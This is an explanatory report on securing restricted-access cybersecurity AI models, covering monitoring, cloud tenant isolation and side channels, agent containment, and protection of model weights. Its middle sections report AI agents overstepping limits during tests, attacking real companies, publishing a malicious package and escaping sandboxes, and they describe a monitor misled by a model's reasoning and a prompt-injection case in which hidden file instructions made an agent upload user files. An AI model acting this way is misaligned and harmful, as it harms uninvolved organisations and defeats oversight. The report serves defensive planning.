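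Someone still has to read the text, and this could be an independent reviewer, such as an audit firm whose staff have the necessary clearances. The reviewer could receive every severe alert at the same time as the partner and check a sample of the ones the partner dismissed. At 15 minutes each, reviewing a tenth of the 1,000 false alarms would take about 25 hours, which is affordable. The reviewer shouldn't depend on the partner for its fee, and its contact at the partner shouldn't be the person who handles the alerts. Banks are used to outside auditors, so they may accept one more easily than a reviewer from Anthropic.

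Splitting the encryption key can prevent anyone from reading the text alone. In a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the number at which a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis. The partner, the developer and the reviewer each get a different point on the line. Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and find the key.

With a key of 7 and a slope of 3, for example, the three points are (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). The holders of the first and third can work out that the line rises by 6 over 2 steps, so its slope is 3 and it crosses the vertical axis at 10 − 3 = 7, which is the key. Someone with only (1, 10) can't tell what the key is, because a line through that point can cross the axis at any number. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so one point reveals nothing about the key.

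Normally, the partner and the reviewer would open a flagged transcript together. If the partner were the suspect, the developer and the reviewer could open it without the partner, but the developer could never open it alone. This arrangement protects the text from unauthorized reading but not from deletion, so a second encrypted copy would have to be kept where the partner can't erase it. The automated monitor also has to read everything continuously, so it would need access to the key inside protected hardware.

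Some partners would refuse to split the key. Wells Fargo praised EFS because its logs stay "in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys", and a split key would end that sole control. A bank may also worry that a court could order the developer and the reviewer to open its files. The bank's position is reasonable for Fable, which has full safeguards and which anyone can buy. But sole control by the user seems too generous for a model that writes exploits on request, and a developer could require shared custody for the stronger tiers but not for ordinary use.

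### Government and classified use

Government agencies have even stronger reasons to keep a developer from seeing their use, because their prompts may describe weaknesses in military systems. Even OpenAI's two facts, a category and a severity, could reveal that an agency was preparing an operation. Agencies also do classified work on air-gapped networks, where the developer may see nothing.

Only part of the arrangement for Mythos in Amazon's government cloud is public. If the usual Bedrock rules apply there, AWS shares no text with Anthropic, and only organizations exempt from the retention rule can take part. Anthropic would then have no stored text from an agency's use of Mythos, and AWS might have none either. Anthropic would have to rely on checks of individual requests, which are looser for Mythos than for Fable, and on what the agency chose to report.

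Anthropic's 30-day rule lists where the company offers covered models: its own apps and platform, and the commercial services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list includes no classified networks, so the public rules don't show whether any agency runs Mythos on one, who would monitor it there or who could turn it off.

The agency could monitor its own use instead, but internal monitoring was missing or ineffective in the CIA and Air National Guard leaks. An inspector general or another office outside the unit using the model could hold the chained hashes and review severe alerts. This would keep secrets inside the government without leaving the unit to investigate itself. Anthropic or OpenAI could require this before granting access, and could ask for a yearly count of alerts and confirmed misuse that reveals no targets. An agency with enough bargaining power might refuse even that, and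 the developer would have to decide whether to give it access anyway.

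## Isolating tenants from each other and agents from the partner's network

A partner that keeps its prompts in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, still stores them on hardware shared with other customers. The model's host also serves many customers from the same machines. Tenant isolation is meant to keep those customers from reaching one another's data. The partner's own network needs different protection, because an agent can run commands there and may reach systems unrelated to its task.

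### What separates customers who share a machine

Few customers need a whole server all the time, so cloud companies divide each one among several. They use a combination of barriers:

- A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor shares out the real processor and memory.
- A container is a lighter package that holds a program and its files. Containers on one machine share a kernel, so a flaw in the kernel, or in the software that starts the containers, can expose all of them.
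- Identity checks decide which account may use which service.
- Network rules decide which machines may connect to each other.
- Encryption keys protect stored data. If each customer has a separate key, a neighbor who copies the wrong files can't read them.

The barriers can also be stacked. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude runs code for chat users in a container protected by gVisor, which handles many of the code's requests itself instead of passing them to the shared kernel.

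### Spying on a neighbor

Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) showed in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* that a stranger could rent a virtual machine on the same physical server as a chosen target in Amazon's cloud. They first rented many virtual machines and found that internal network addresses followed a pattern based on location and machine type, so a target's address revealed roughly where it was. They then launched new machines and checked, partly by measuring network delays, whether any were on the target's server. Launching machines in bulk placed them on the same server as about 8% of the targets, and launching them just after a target had started raised the success rate to about 40%.

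One tenant can spy on another without breaking through the hypervisor, because both use the same processor cache, a small, fast memory. The spying tenant fills the cache, waits, and times how long its data takes to read back. Slow reads mean that the other tenant has pushed some of the data out. Ristenpart and colleagues used this kind of side channel to estimate how busy another tenant's website was and, on their own test equipment, to detect when keys were pressed.

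*Researchers show how side-channel attacks can be used to steal encryption keys* (2015) reported that researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute later recovered RSA encryption keys from a neighboring tenant on Amazon's servers, even though cloud companies and the makers of encryption software had tried to prevent it.

By then the large clouds had moved customers into private virtual networks, which made the old address map useless. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, also from 2015, still found new ways to detect a shared server at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An attacker was about ten times as likely to end up on a target's server as they would have been under a placement policy designed for security.

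These attacks take skill and patience, and nearly all the public examples come from researchers. A partner can avoid them on its own side by renting whole servers that no other tenant uses. It can't do the same for the machines that run the model unless the host offers dedicated capacity.

### Flaws in the services around the barrier

Mistakes in the services built on top of virtual machines and containers have exposed far more data than side channels have. In August 2021 the cloud security company Wiz reported a flaw it called ChaosDB in Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service. Microsoft had added a notebook feature that let customers run code next to their data. Wiz's researchers gained administrator rights inside their own notebook's container, which also held the firewall rules confining them. They deleted the rules, reached Microsoft's internal management systems and obtained credentials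 for the databases of several thousand other customers.

Microsoft turned the feature off within 48 hours of hearing about the flaw and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used it. But the exposed database keys were long-lived, so customers had to replace them themselves.

Wiz found similar problems at companies that host AI models. In 2024 its researchers uploaded a model to Hugging Face that ran their code when the service loaded it, and they used that foothold to gain permissions that could have exposed other customers' private models. At Replicate, another host, they reached a queue that carried many customers' requests and could have read or changed other customers' prompts and answers. Both companies fixed the flaws. The Replicate case is more relevant to a restricted-access program, because prompts and answers contain a partner's secrets.

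Software that connects containers to graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, has also had flaws that let containers break out of their isolation. In September 2024 Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that let a malicious container read the host machine's files, and potentially those of every other customer on that machine. Wiz estimated that about a third of cloud environments had a vulnerable version. NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete, and in July 2025 Wiz disclosed another serious escape flaw in the same toolkit.

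An attacker must be able to run their own container to exploit flaws like these. A partner that only sends text to a hosted model can't do that, so the danger is greatest when a host runs a restricted model on the same machines where it rents processors to strangers. A partner should ask whether its host does this.

In 2022 Wiz published PEACH, a framework for judging how well a service isolates its customers from each other. The reviewer first looks at how much a customer can do through the service. A tool that runs any code the customer writes gives an attacker far more options than a form with three fields. The reviewer then identifies the barrier between customers, such as a virtual machine or a container, and checks five things that affect how well it holds.

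| What PEACH checks | A question for the host of a restricted model |
|---|---|
| Privileges | If an intruder takes over the component serving one partner, what else can that component read or change? |
| Encryption | Does each partner's data have its own key, including logs and backups? |
| Authentication | Does each partner's component have its own credentials, or do they all share one? |
| Connectivity | Can one partner's component connect to another's, or to the host's management systems? |
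| Hygiene | Would an intruder find leftover keys, tools or logs? |

Cosmos DB failed on connectivity because its network rules were placed where the customer could remove them. By the reasoning in PEACH, a hosted sandbox where agents run code needs a stronger barrier than a service that only returns text.

### What response times give away

Prompt caching gives language-model services their own side channel. Processing a long prompt takes a lot of computation, so a host often saves the intermediate results and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way, which lets the second answer start sooner. If customers share this cache, one of them can send a guessed prompt, time the answer and learn whether somebody else recently sent the same text.

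In 2025 Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford published an audit of 17 companies that sell access to language models. They sent a prompt repeatedly from one account, then tested statistically whether the same prompt ran faster from a second account than new random prompts did. Eight companies cached prompts, and seven of them, including OpenAI, shared the cache among customers. After the researchers told the companies, at least five made changes, such as giving each customer a separate cache.

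An attacker who can only confirm guesses about another user's prompt can sometimes still reconstruct it. Wu and colleagues showed this in 2025 on open-source software for running models. The attacker tests possible next words until one turns out to be cached, recovering the prompt one piece at a time.

Someone who can watch a partner's network traffic may be able to learn some of what the model writes, even without sharing a machine with the partner. Many services send answers one word fragment at a time, and encryption hides the letters but not the length of each fragment. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used those lengths to reconstruct 29% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 55%. OpenAI and Cloudflare responded by adding padding to disguise the lengths.

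In 2025, Microsoft researchers found that the sizes and timing of encrypted packets could reveal a conversation's topic. They tested this attack, which they called Whisper Leak, on 28 models. In one simulation, there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. For many of the models, every conversation the researchers flagged was on that topic, though they found only 5–20% of the conversations that were. OpenAI and Microsoft then began adding random text of varying length to each response.

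Even the topic of a partner's prompts can be sensitive. Suppose the host shares its cache between tenants, and an outsider knows the standard instructions that a scanning tool sends before each product's name. The outsider adds 1,000 product names to those instructions, one at a time, and tests whether each prompt is already cached. If the test recognizes a cached prompt 80% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the outsider gets a shortlist of about 11 names that probably includes the right one. Repeating the test helps little, because the outsider's first try puts each guess into the cache.

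An attacker who learns that a large company is scanning a particular product knows where to look for flaws. A sudden rise in activity on that product might suggest that the company has found one. An attacker with a strong model of their own may be able to find the flaw from either hint.

Separate caches prevent the first of these leaks. OpenAI now keeps prompt caches separate for each organization, and Anthropic does so for each workspace on its own platform. Padding reduces the leak through network traffic but makes each response slightly larger, and random delays would make it slower. Both drawbacks are minor compared with a leak of a partner's code, so a host should accept them for restricted models even if it doesn't accept them for all customers.

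### Claude's attacks on real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a zero-day to break out of a test environment and had then entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

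The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its intended target and attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and opening a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning in all four runs included the conclusion that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

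Claude Mythos 5 built a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malicious code. The model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure.

The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

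None of these attacks required a new vulnerability. Weak passwords and services that required no login were enough for much of the work. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing, and neither had noticed the attack.

At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, after it had found a fourth incident, from January, that the July search had missed, and had tested the earlier explanation by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence.

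Making it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better to information about permission, and attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored finishing the task and had been reckless about harm.

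This behavior has also occurred when a model was given internet access deliberately rather than by mistake. In tests where the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But a partner with Red Team Access may tell it to do that on the partner's own systems. Anthropic also found that the filters on its general model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three main attacks. Partners use Mythos because it lacks those filters, so they need other protection.

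### How much newer models have improved

In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. This is a large improvement over Mythos 5, but a partner may run thousands of tasks. If each task had an independent 3.1% chance of such a breach, the chance of at least one would reach 50% after 22 tasks and about 96% after 100.

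A partner with a well-built sandbox should see a lower rate, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to give the model an opening. The test could also underestimate the problem, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Real sandboxes have flaws too. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw that model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

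*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), recommends that organizations doing sensitive work treat an AI model as a possible insider. Like an employee, an agent has authorized access and can do harm with it, intentionally or by mistake. The memo goes too far in calling this risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. A partner can test a model hundreds of times before trusting it and can record everything it does, neither of which is possible with an employee. But the threat of prison doesn't deter a model, and every partner runs the same one, so a bad tendency could cause trouble at many partners in the same week, whereas disloyal employees usually act separately.

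### Containing an agent on a partner's network

If an engineer at the bank from the earlier example runs an agent under their own account, the agent can open every file and system the engineer can. The bank should assume the agent will sometimes try to do things it shouldn't, and set up its systems so that these attempts fail.

A partner can start by running the agent in a dedicated, sealed environment like the one for testing exploits, with made-up customer data in place of real records. Since August, Anthropic has asked organizations that test its pre-release models without the usual cyber safeguards to have the model look for a way out of the sandbox before testing begins. People supervise the attempt closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

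Anthropic also asks these testers to confirm that the task can be done. This matters because two of the three July incidents began when the model couldn't reach its intended target. If the bank's test server crashes overnight, the agent should stop rather than look for another one.

The agent needs its own identity, with credentials that cover only this project and expire when the project ends. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, recommends granting "the narrowest capability that still completes the task". A separate identity also lets the bank distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's in the logs.

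In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that looked harmless but included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending its contents to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter had little to flag because the request came from a legitimate user. Either keeping the file out of Claude's environment or blocking the outgoing message would have prevented the theft.

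Blocking outbound traffic would also have prevented the attacks on real companies in July. But a hosted model still needs one connection, to the host's servers, and that connection can leak data. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude Cowork, an Anthropic desktop agent, upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the session's own credential, which blocks uploads to anyone else's account.

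The prompt can also help, though it can't enforce anything. Anthropic's July prompts falsely stated that the model had no internet access, and they didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic now advises naming the permitted targets and actions and phrasing limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a clear rule even if somebody misconfigures the network. If the prompt instead states falsely that there is no internet, the model has a reason to think that whatever it finds must be part of the exercise.

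The bank needs to monitor the agent while it works, since the runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of those runs. Its new live monitors, which block dangerous actions before they happen, reliably caught this behavior. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. The bank's monitor should therefore check the agent's commands and network connections against a list of permitted targets, regardless of the model's reasoning.

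Strong isolation makes agents harder to monitor in one respect, because the security software that companies often install on each computer to watch for suspicious programs can't see inside a virtual machine running there. Cowork lets administrators collect its logs afterward, which Anthropic admits is not the same as live monitoring. The bank can put its monitor inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gains control of the virtual machine could disable it. A second monitor on the network outside wouldn't have that weakness.

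Human approval works best when people have few decisions to make. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93% of its requests for permission, and paid less attention as the requests piled up. The figure suggests that many approvals had become routine, though it doesn't show that users approved anything dangerous, since most requests were probably harmless. When Anthropic put the agent in a sandbox where it could do safe things without asking, requests fell by 84%.

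The bank can require human approval only for actions that would be hard to undo, such as changing a live system, publishing code or connecting to a new machine. Better still, the agent can propose a patch that an engineer reviews and installs with credentials the agent never has. The agent then can't change the payment system by itself, even if a tired engineer approves everything else.

### Who is responsible when an agent oversteps

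Anthropic's *Security model* gives customers who run an agent's sandbox on their own equipment most of the duty to contain the agent. Anthropic secures the parts it runs, including the separation between customers. The customer is responsible for the sandbox's software, outbound connections, stored credentials, tool permissions and records.

Anthropic doesn't inspect the sandbox and can't detect whether someone has tampered with the software in it. It can notice unusual use of a key but can't know that the key has leaked.

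That division describes who must secure what, but not who pays if an agent breaks into another company. OpenAI's August contract came closer to settling this, because its uncapped indemnity, read literally, would make the partner pay even for an attack that no employee asked for.

Only the partner can contain the agent and decide what it may access, which is a good argument for making the partner responsible. But the developer trains the model and is usually the first to learn of its dangerous tendencies, and the partner can't prepare for one that the developer doesn't disclose. A fairer contract would hold the partner liable for harm that the agreed containment would have prevented, and the developer liable for harm caused by a dangerous tendency it knew about and didn't disclose.

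The July incidents involved a developer, a contractor that built the environments, and victims that had no contract with either of them covering the tests. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It notified the contractor and began contacting the victims three days after identifying the incidents.

A partner might be slower to come forward. OpenAI's contract required partners to report misuse, but it is unclear whether that covered an agent that exceeded its instructions without anyone misusing it. The developers could remove the doubt by requiring partners to notify the developer and the victim, within a fixed time, of any unauthorized access by an agent. Anthropic said in August that it was developing containment practices for organizations with access to Mythos 5, and a reporting rule would belong among them.

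## When the partner holds the model weights

If a hosted agent gets out of control on a partner's network, the developer can stop it by refusing its next request. When the partner holds the weights, the model runs on the partner's machines without sending requests to the developer, so the partner decides how long it runs.

### What the developer gives up

The developer's biggest loss is the power to revoke access. If partners had held copies of Claude Mythos 5 when the government suspended access in June, Anthropic could only have asked them to delete the files. A partner can sign a statement that it deleted its copy, but it can't prove that it has no others.

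The developer also can't see how the partner uses the model, because there is no hosted traffic to log. The developer can't retire an old version either, so a partner with a copy of Mythos 5 could keep using it for years, even though later models were less reckless in Anthropic's tests.

Safeguards are easy to lose too. The filters that screen requests are separate programs, so a partner can leave them off. Refusals are part of the model, but further training can remove most of them, as OpenAI's training did for GPT-5.6-Cyber. A partner with the weights, enough computing power and some expertise could try something similar.

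Running the model costs little compared with training it. In its report on securing model weights, the US research organization RAND (2024) cited an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It said that a thief who had the weights would need only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they might be able to work out from the weights. A hosting partner doesn't have to work out the architecture, because it gets working software along with the weights.

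Partners still have good reasons to want their own copy of the weights. They can keep their source code and details of unpatched flaws on their own systems, and nobody else can suddenly stop their defensive work.

### Where weights already sit on other people's machines

Cloud platforms are the most common case. When Anthropic or OpenAI offers a model through Amazon, the weights leave the developer's premises, but the partner can't access them. The developer has to trust the cloud company, which has guarded buildings and a large business to lose.

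Google sells its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centers through Google Distributed Cloud. In the connected version, Google manages the hardware on the customer's site, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. Google also offers an air-gapped version. SC Media listed Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI among the early customers.

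Cirrascale, a company that rents out computing power, offers Gemini on machines that Google doesn't own. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware and that the arrangement is "completely outside of Google", according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). He also said that customers get the full model.

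OpenAI has put a model on a government supercomputer. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported in January that OpenAI and Microsoft would install a reasoning model on Venado, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August, Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine.

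| Arrangement | Where the machines are | Who controls them | How the developer could end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Cloud company's data center | Cloud company | Ask the cloud company to withdraw the model |
| Gemini, connected version | Customer's site | Google manages them, but the customer controls the building | Through the hardware it manages |
| Gemini through Cirrascale, air-gapped | Cirrascale's or the customer's site | Cirrascale or the customer | Not over a network; Google relies on the contract and on protections in the hardware |
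| o3 on Venado | Los Alamos | The laboratory | Not over the internet; OpenAI relies on its agreement with the government |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI supported running its latest models on ordinary businesses' premises in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. OpenAI evidently made an exception for a nuclear weapons laboratory. Gemini and o3 were also on general sale, so handing over their weights was less risky than handing over those of a model like Mythos would be.

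### Which security level could a partner reach?

RAND's report defines five security levels for weights, based on the attackers that each level should stop. It drew on interviews with 32 experts.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access controls, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security tests |
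| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Dedicated machines, software that lets staff use the weights without reading them, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

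The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for that level.

RAND's requirements give some idea of how partners would do, though RAND didn't grade them. A large bank probably meets most of SL2 and parts of SL3, while many hospitals and water utilities would struggle to reach SL2. One SL3 measure is a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. A bank with 100,000 employees would need 5,000 security staff, and a ten-person testing firm would need 24.

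The AI companies are at roughly SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that followed the April intrusion at Anthropic's vendor. A partner at SL2 would hold the same weights with weaker protection, and a thief can choose the easiest copy to steal. If each of ten partners had an independent 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%.

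But a partner's copy can be easier to protect. An AI company has to let its researchers examine and change the model while also serving it to millions of customers. A partner that only sends prompts and reads answers can restrict access to the machine much more tightly. Los Alamos also has guards and a classified network, so its physical security may well be better than OpenAI's. These protections wouldn't necessarily stop an insider, as the leaks by Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira showed.

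### What an outbound limit can stop

Model weights are much larger than the model's answers, so a limit on how much data can leave the machine can slow theft of the weights while still letting answers through. If a model takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the machine can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, copying all the weights takes 1,000 days, or almost three years.

A gigabyte a day adds up to 36.5% of a 1-terabyte model in a year. RAND suggested much stricter limits. For some SL3 systems, it gave the example of letting out less than 1% of the weights' size per year, and for SL4 it suggested a limit of around 5% on all connections combined.

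However, a thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but a version rounded to 4 bits works fairly well and is a quarter of the size. Many large models are also partly made up of specialized sections called experts, and RAND warned that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 GB a day | At 5% a year (50 GB) | At 1% a year (10 GB) |
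|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days | 20 years | 100 years |
| A 4-bit version | 250 GB | 250 days | 5 years | 25 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 62.5 GB | 63 days | 15 months | About 6 years |

RAND therefore recommended setting the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than the file.

An intruder who controls several accounts can also combine their individual limits. RAND suggested that each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One researcher would need 83 years to copy a terabyte of weights, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or five months for the 4-bit version.

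A single partner can accept a much tighter limit on outgoing data than a company that serves the public. A token takes up about four bytes of text, so a partner that needs only 10 million tokens a day could manage with a daily limit of 40 megabytes. At that rate, it would take 68 years to send out a terabyte.

None of this protects outputs much. The 1,000-byte core of Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit would take less than a tenth of a second to send, even if the limit of 1 gigabyte a day were spread evenly over the day. Know-how about building models is also hard to contain, because a short conversation can convey some of it, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out.

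The partner may also be able to remove the limit. If software enforces it, an administrator can change the setting. SL4 calls for limits in hardware, such as a cable with limited capacity, but the machine's owner can replace the cable. Someone who can remove a disk doesn't need the network, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. Peter Williams used a portable drive to get around Trenchant's air gap.

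### Confidential computing, step by step

Encryption makes a stolen disk useless, but a model can't run while its weights are encrypted. Confidential computing deals with this by decrypting them only inside the protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. For a bank that runs a model in its own data center, the process could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the bank, but keeps the key.
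2. The bank starts the protected environment. The processor encrypts everything the environment puts in the machine's main memory, so the bank's administrators see only scrambled data.
3. The environment creates a public key and a private key, and never lets the private one out.
4. The processor produces an attestation, a signed statement about the software in the environment. It includes a hash of that software, the new public key, and a random number that the developer has just sent, which prevents the bank from reusing an old statement. The processor signs it with a secret key that the chip maker can vouch for.
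5. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip with up-to-date protections, and that the hash matches a program it has approved.
6. The developer encrypts the key to the weights with the environment's public key and sends it over. Only that environment can open it.
7. The approved program decrypts the weights and answers the bank's prompts. It has no function for printing or copying the weights. If it uses graphics processors, they need their own protection and attestation.
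8. When the bank turns the machine off, the decrypted weights and the keys disappear from memory. The next start requires a new attestation and a new release of the key.

Google uses a version of this for Gemini. Google Cloud's documentation describes protecting the weights with confidential virtual machines and attestation, and VentureBeat reported that cutting the power to Cirrascale's servers erases the model from them.

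If the hardware works as intended, the developer regains much of the control it gave up. The approved program can include the developer's filters and block further training. The developer can also end access by withholding the key the next time the machine starts.

Revocation is still slower than for a hosted model, because a machine that is already running doesn't need another key. An air-gapped machine also can't contact the developer, so somebody has to bring in the key or run a key server inside the isolated network. The program could be designed to stop after a fixed number of requests. If the bank restarted the machine to reset the count, the machine would need a new key.

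For SL4, RAND requires more than turning on confidential computing. The confidential computing environment must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it, run only audited code that can't output the weights, and withstand physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics processors did not yet meet the requirement for physical attacks.

### The physical attacks of 2025

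In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reported that it requires physical access to the server and a device placed between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The device records the encrypted data travelling between the processor and the memory. Intel's and AMD's encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always looks the same once encrypted. The researchers used the resulting patterns to recover secret keys from the two companies' current protection systems, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, sometimes including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

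Two other attacks that had appeared a few weeks earlier worked on DDR4, an older type of memory than the DDR5 in the TEE.fail tests. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to redirect the processor's memory requests, which gave the researchers access to data that Intel and AMD hardware was supposed to protect. WireTap used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe memory traffic and recover an attestation key from SGX, Intel's older system. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) said the three attacks raised new questions about the technology's security.

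Losing an attestation key is especially serious because the developer relies on attestation to decide whether to release the weights. Someone at the bank could extract the key from one machine and use it to sign a false statement that an ordinary, unprotected program is the approved one. The statement would pass the developer's checks, and the developer would send the key that decrypts the weights. The thief only has to succeed once, because the developer can't take back a decrypted copy.

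With the keys they took from Intel and AMD chips, the researchers could also make an AI program appear to be running under the protection of Nvidia's graphics processors when it wasn't.

Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks fall outside their threat models, the lists of attackers that a product is designed to resist. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a fix for TEE.fail, and neither appears to have announced one since. A new chip could encrypt the same data differently each time, but this takes extra memory and time.

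The chip makers' position is reasonable for a public cloud, because the cloud company guards its buildings and customers mainly want protection from other customers, remote intruders and the host's own software. The position is much less reassuring when a partner hosts the model, because the person with physical access may be the one the developer wants to keep out.

These attacks take skill, and academic researchers, not thieves, carried them out. An honest partner can make them harder by locking the servers in a cage, filming the cage and never letting anyone open it alone. The developer could also supply a sealed machine that shows signs of tampering. These measures help against a disloyal technician. But the partner's leaders control the locks and cameras, and if they want the weights, they may already have a copy by the time the developer sees a broken seal.

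Confidential computing has also had flaws that can be exploited without attaching a device to the memory. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's system, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted data. Chip makers can fix some flaws with updates, and a developer can refuse to send keys to machines that haven't installed them. That check depends on attestation, so it fails if the partner can forge the attestation statement.

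### Checking which model produced an answer

Inference verification lets someone who can't inspect a server test whether its answers came from the declared model. Customers have reason to want this because a host can save money by secretly using a smaller model or rounding the weights to fewer bits. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that were statistically incompatible with the original weights. A partner looking for vulnerabilities could miss flaws if it were given a weaker model.

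The simplest test is to rerun the prompt on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. Models normally choose each token partly at random, but the choice depends on a starting number called a seed. Two servers with the same seed should therefore choose the same tokens, but tiny rounding differences between machines occasionally change the result.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each answer departed from that of a trusted copy of the model. On honest servers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method detected weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly after about 300 tokens, while subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000. It was less reliable when the two servers used different hardware. On one model, the hardware difference meant that the method's standard score no longer reliably detected a small change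 in how randomly the model chose its words.

Those tests covered compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs. A model retrained to stop refusing requests should also give different answers, but perhaps mainly to requests it used to refuse. The tester would therefore need to include some of those requests.

Another check compares the model's internal calculations instead of its words. *TOPLOC* (2025) made no errors in its own tests, but Karvonen and colleagues said that its single threshold for all models failed to catch small changes such as rounded weights. They also pointed out that a server could write any text and then run it through the right model to produce the expected internal values.

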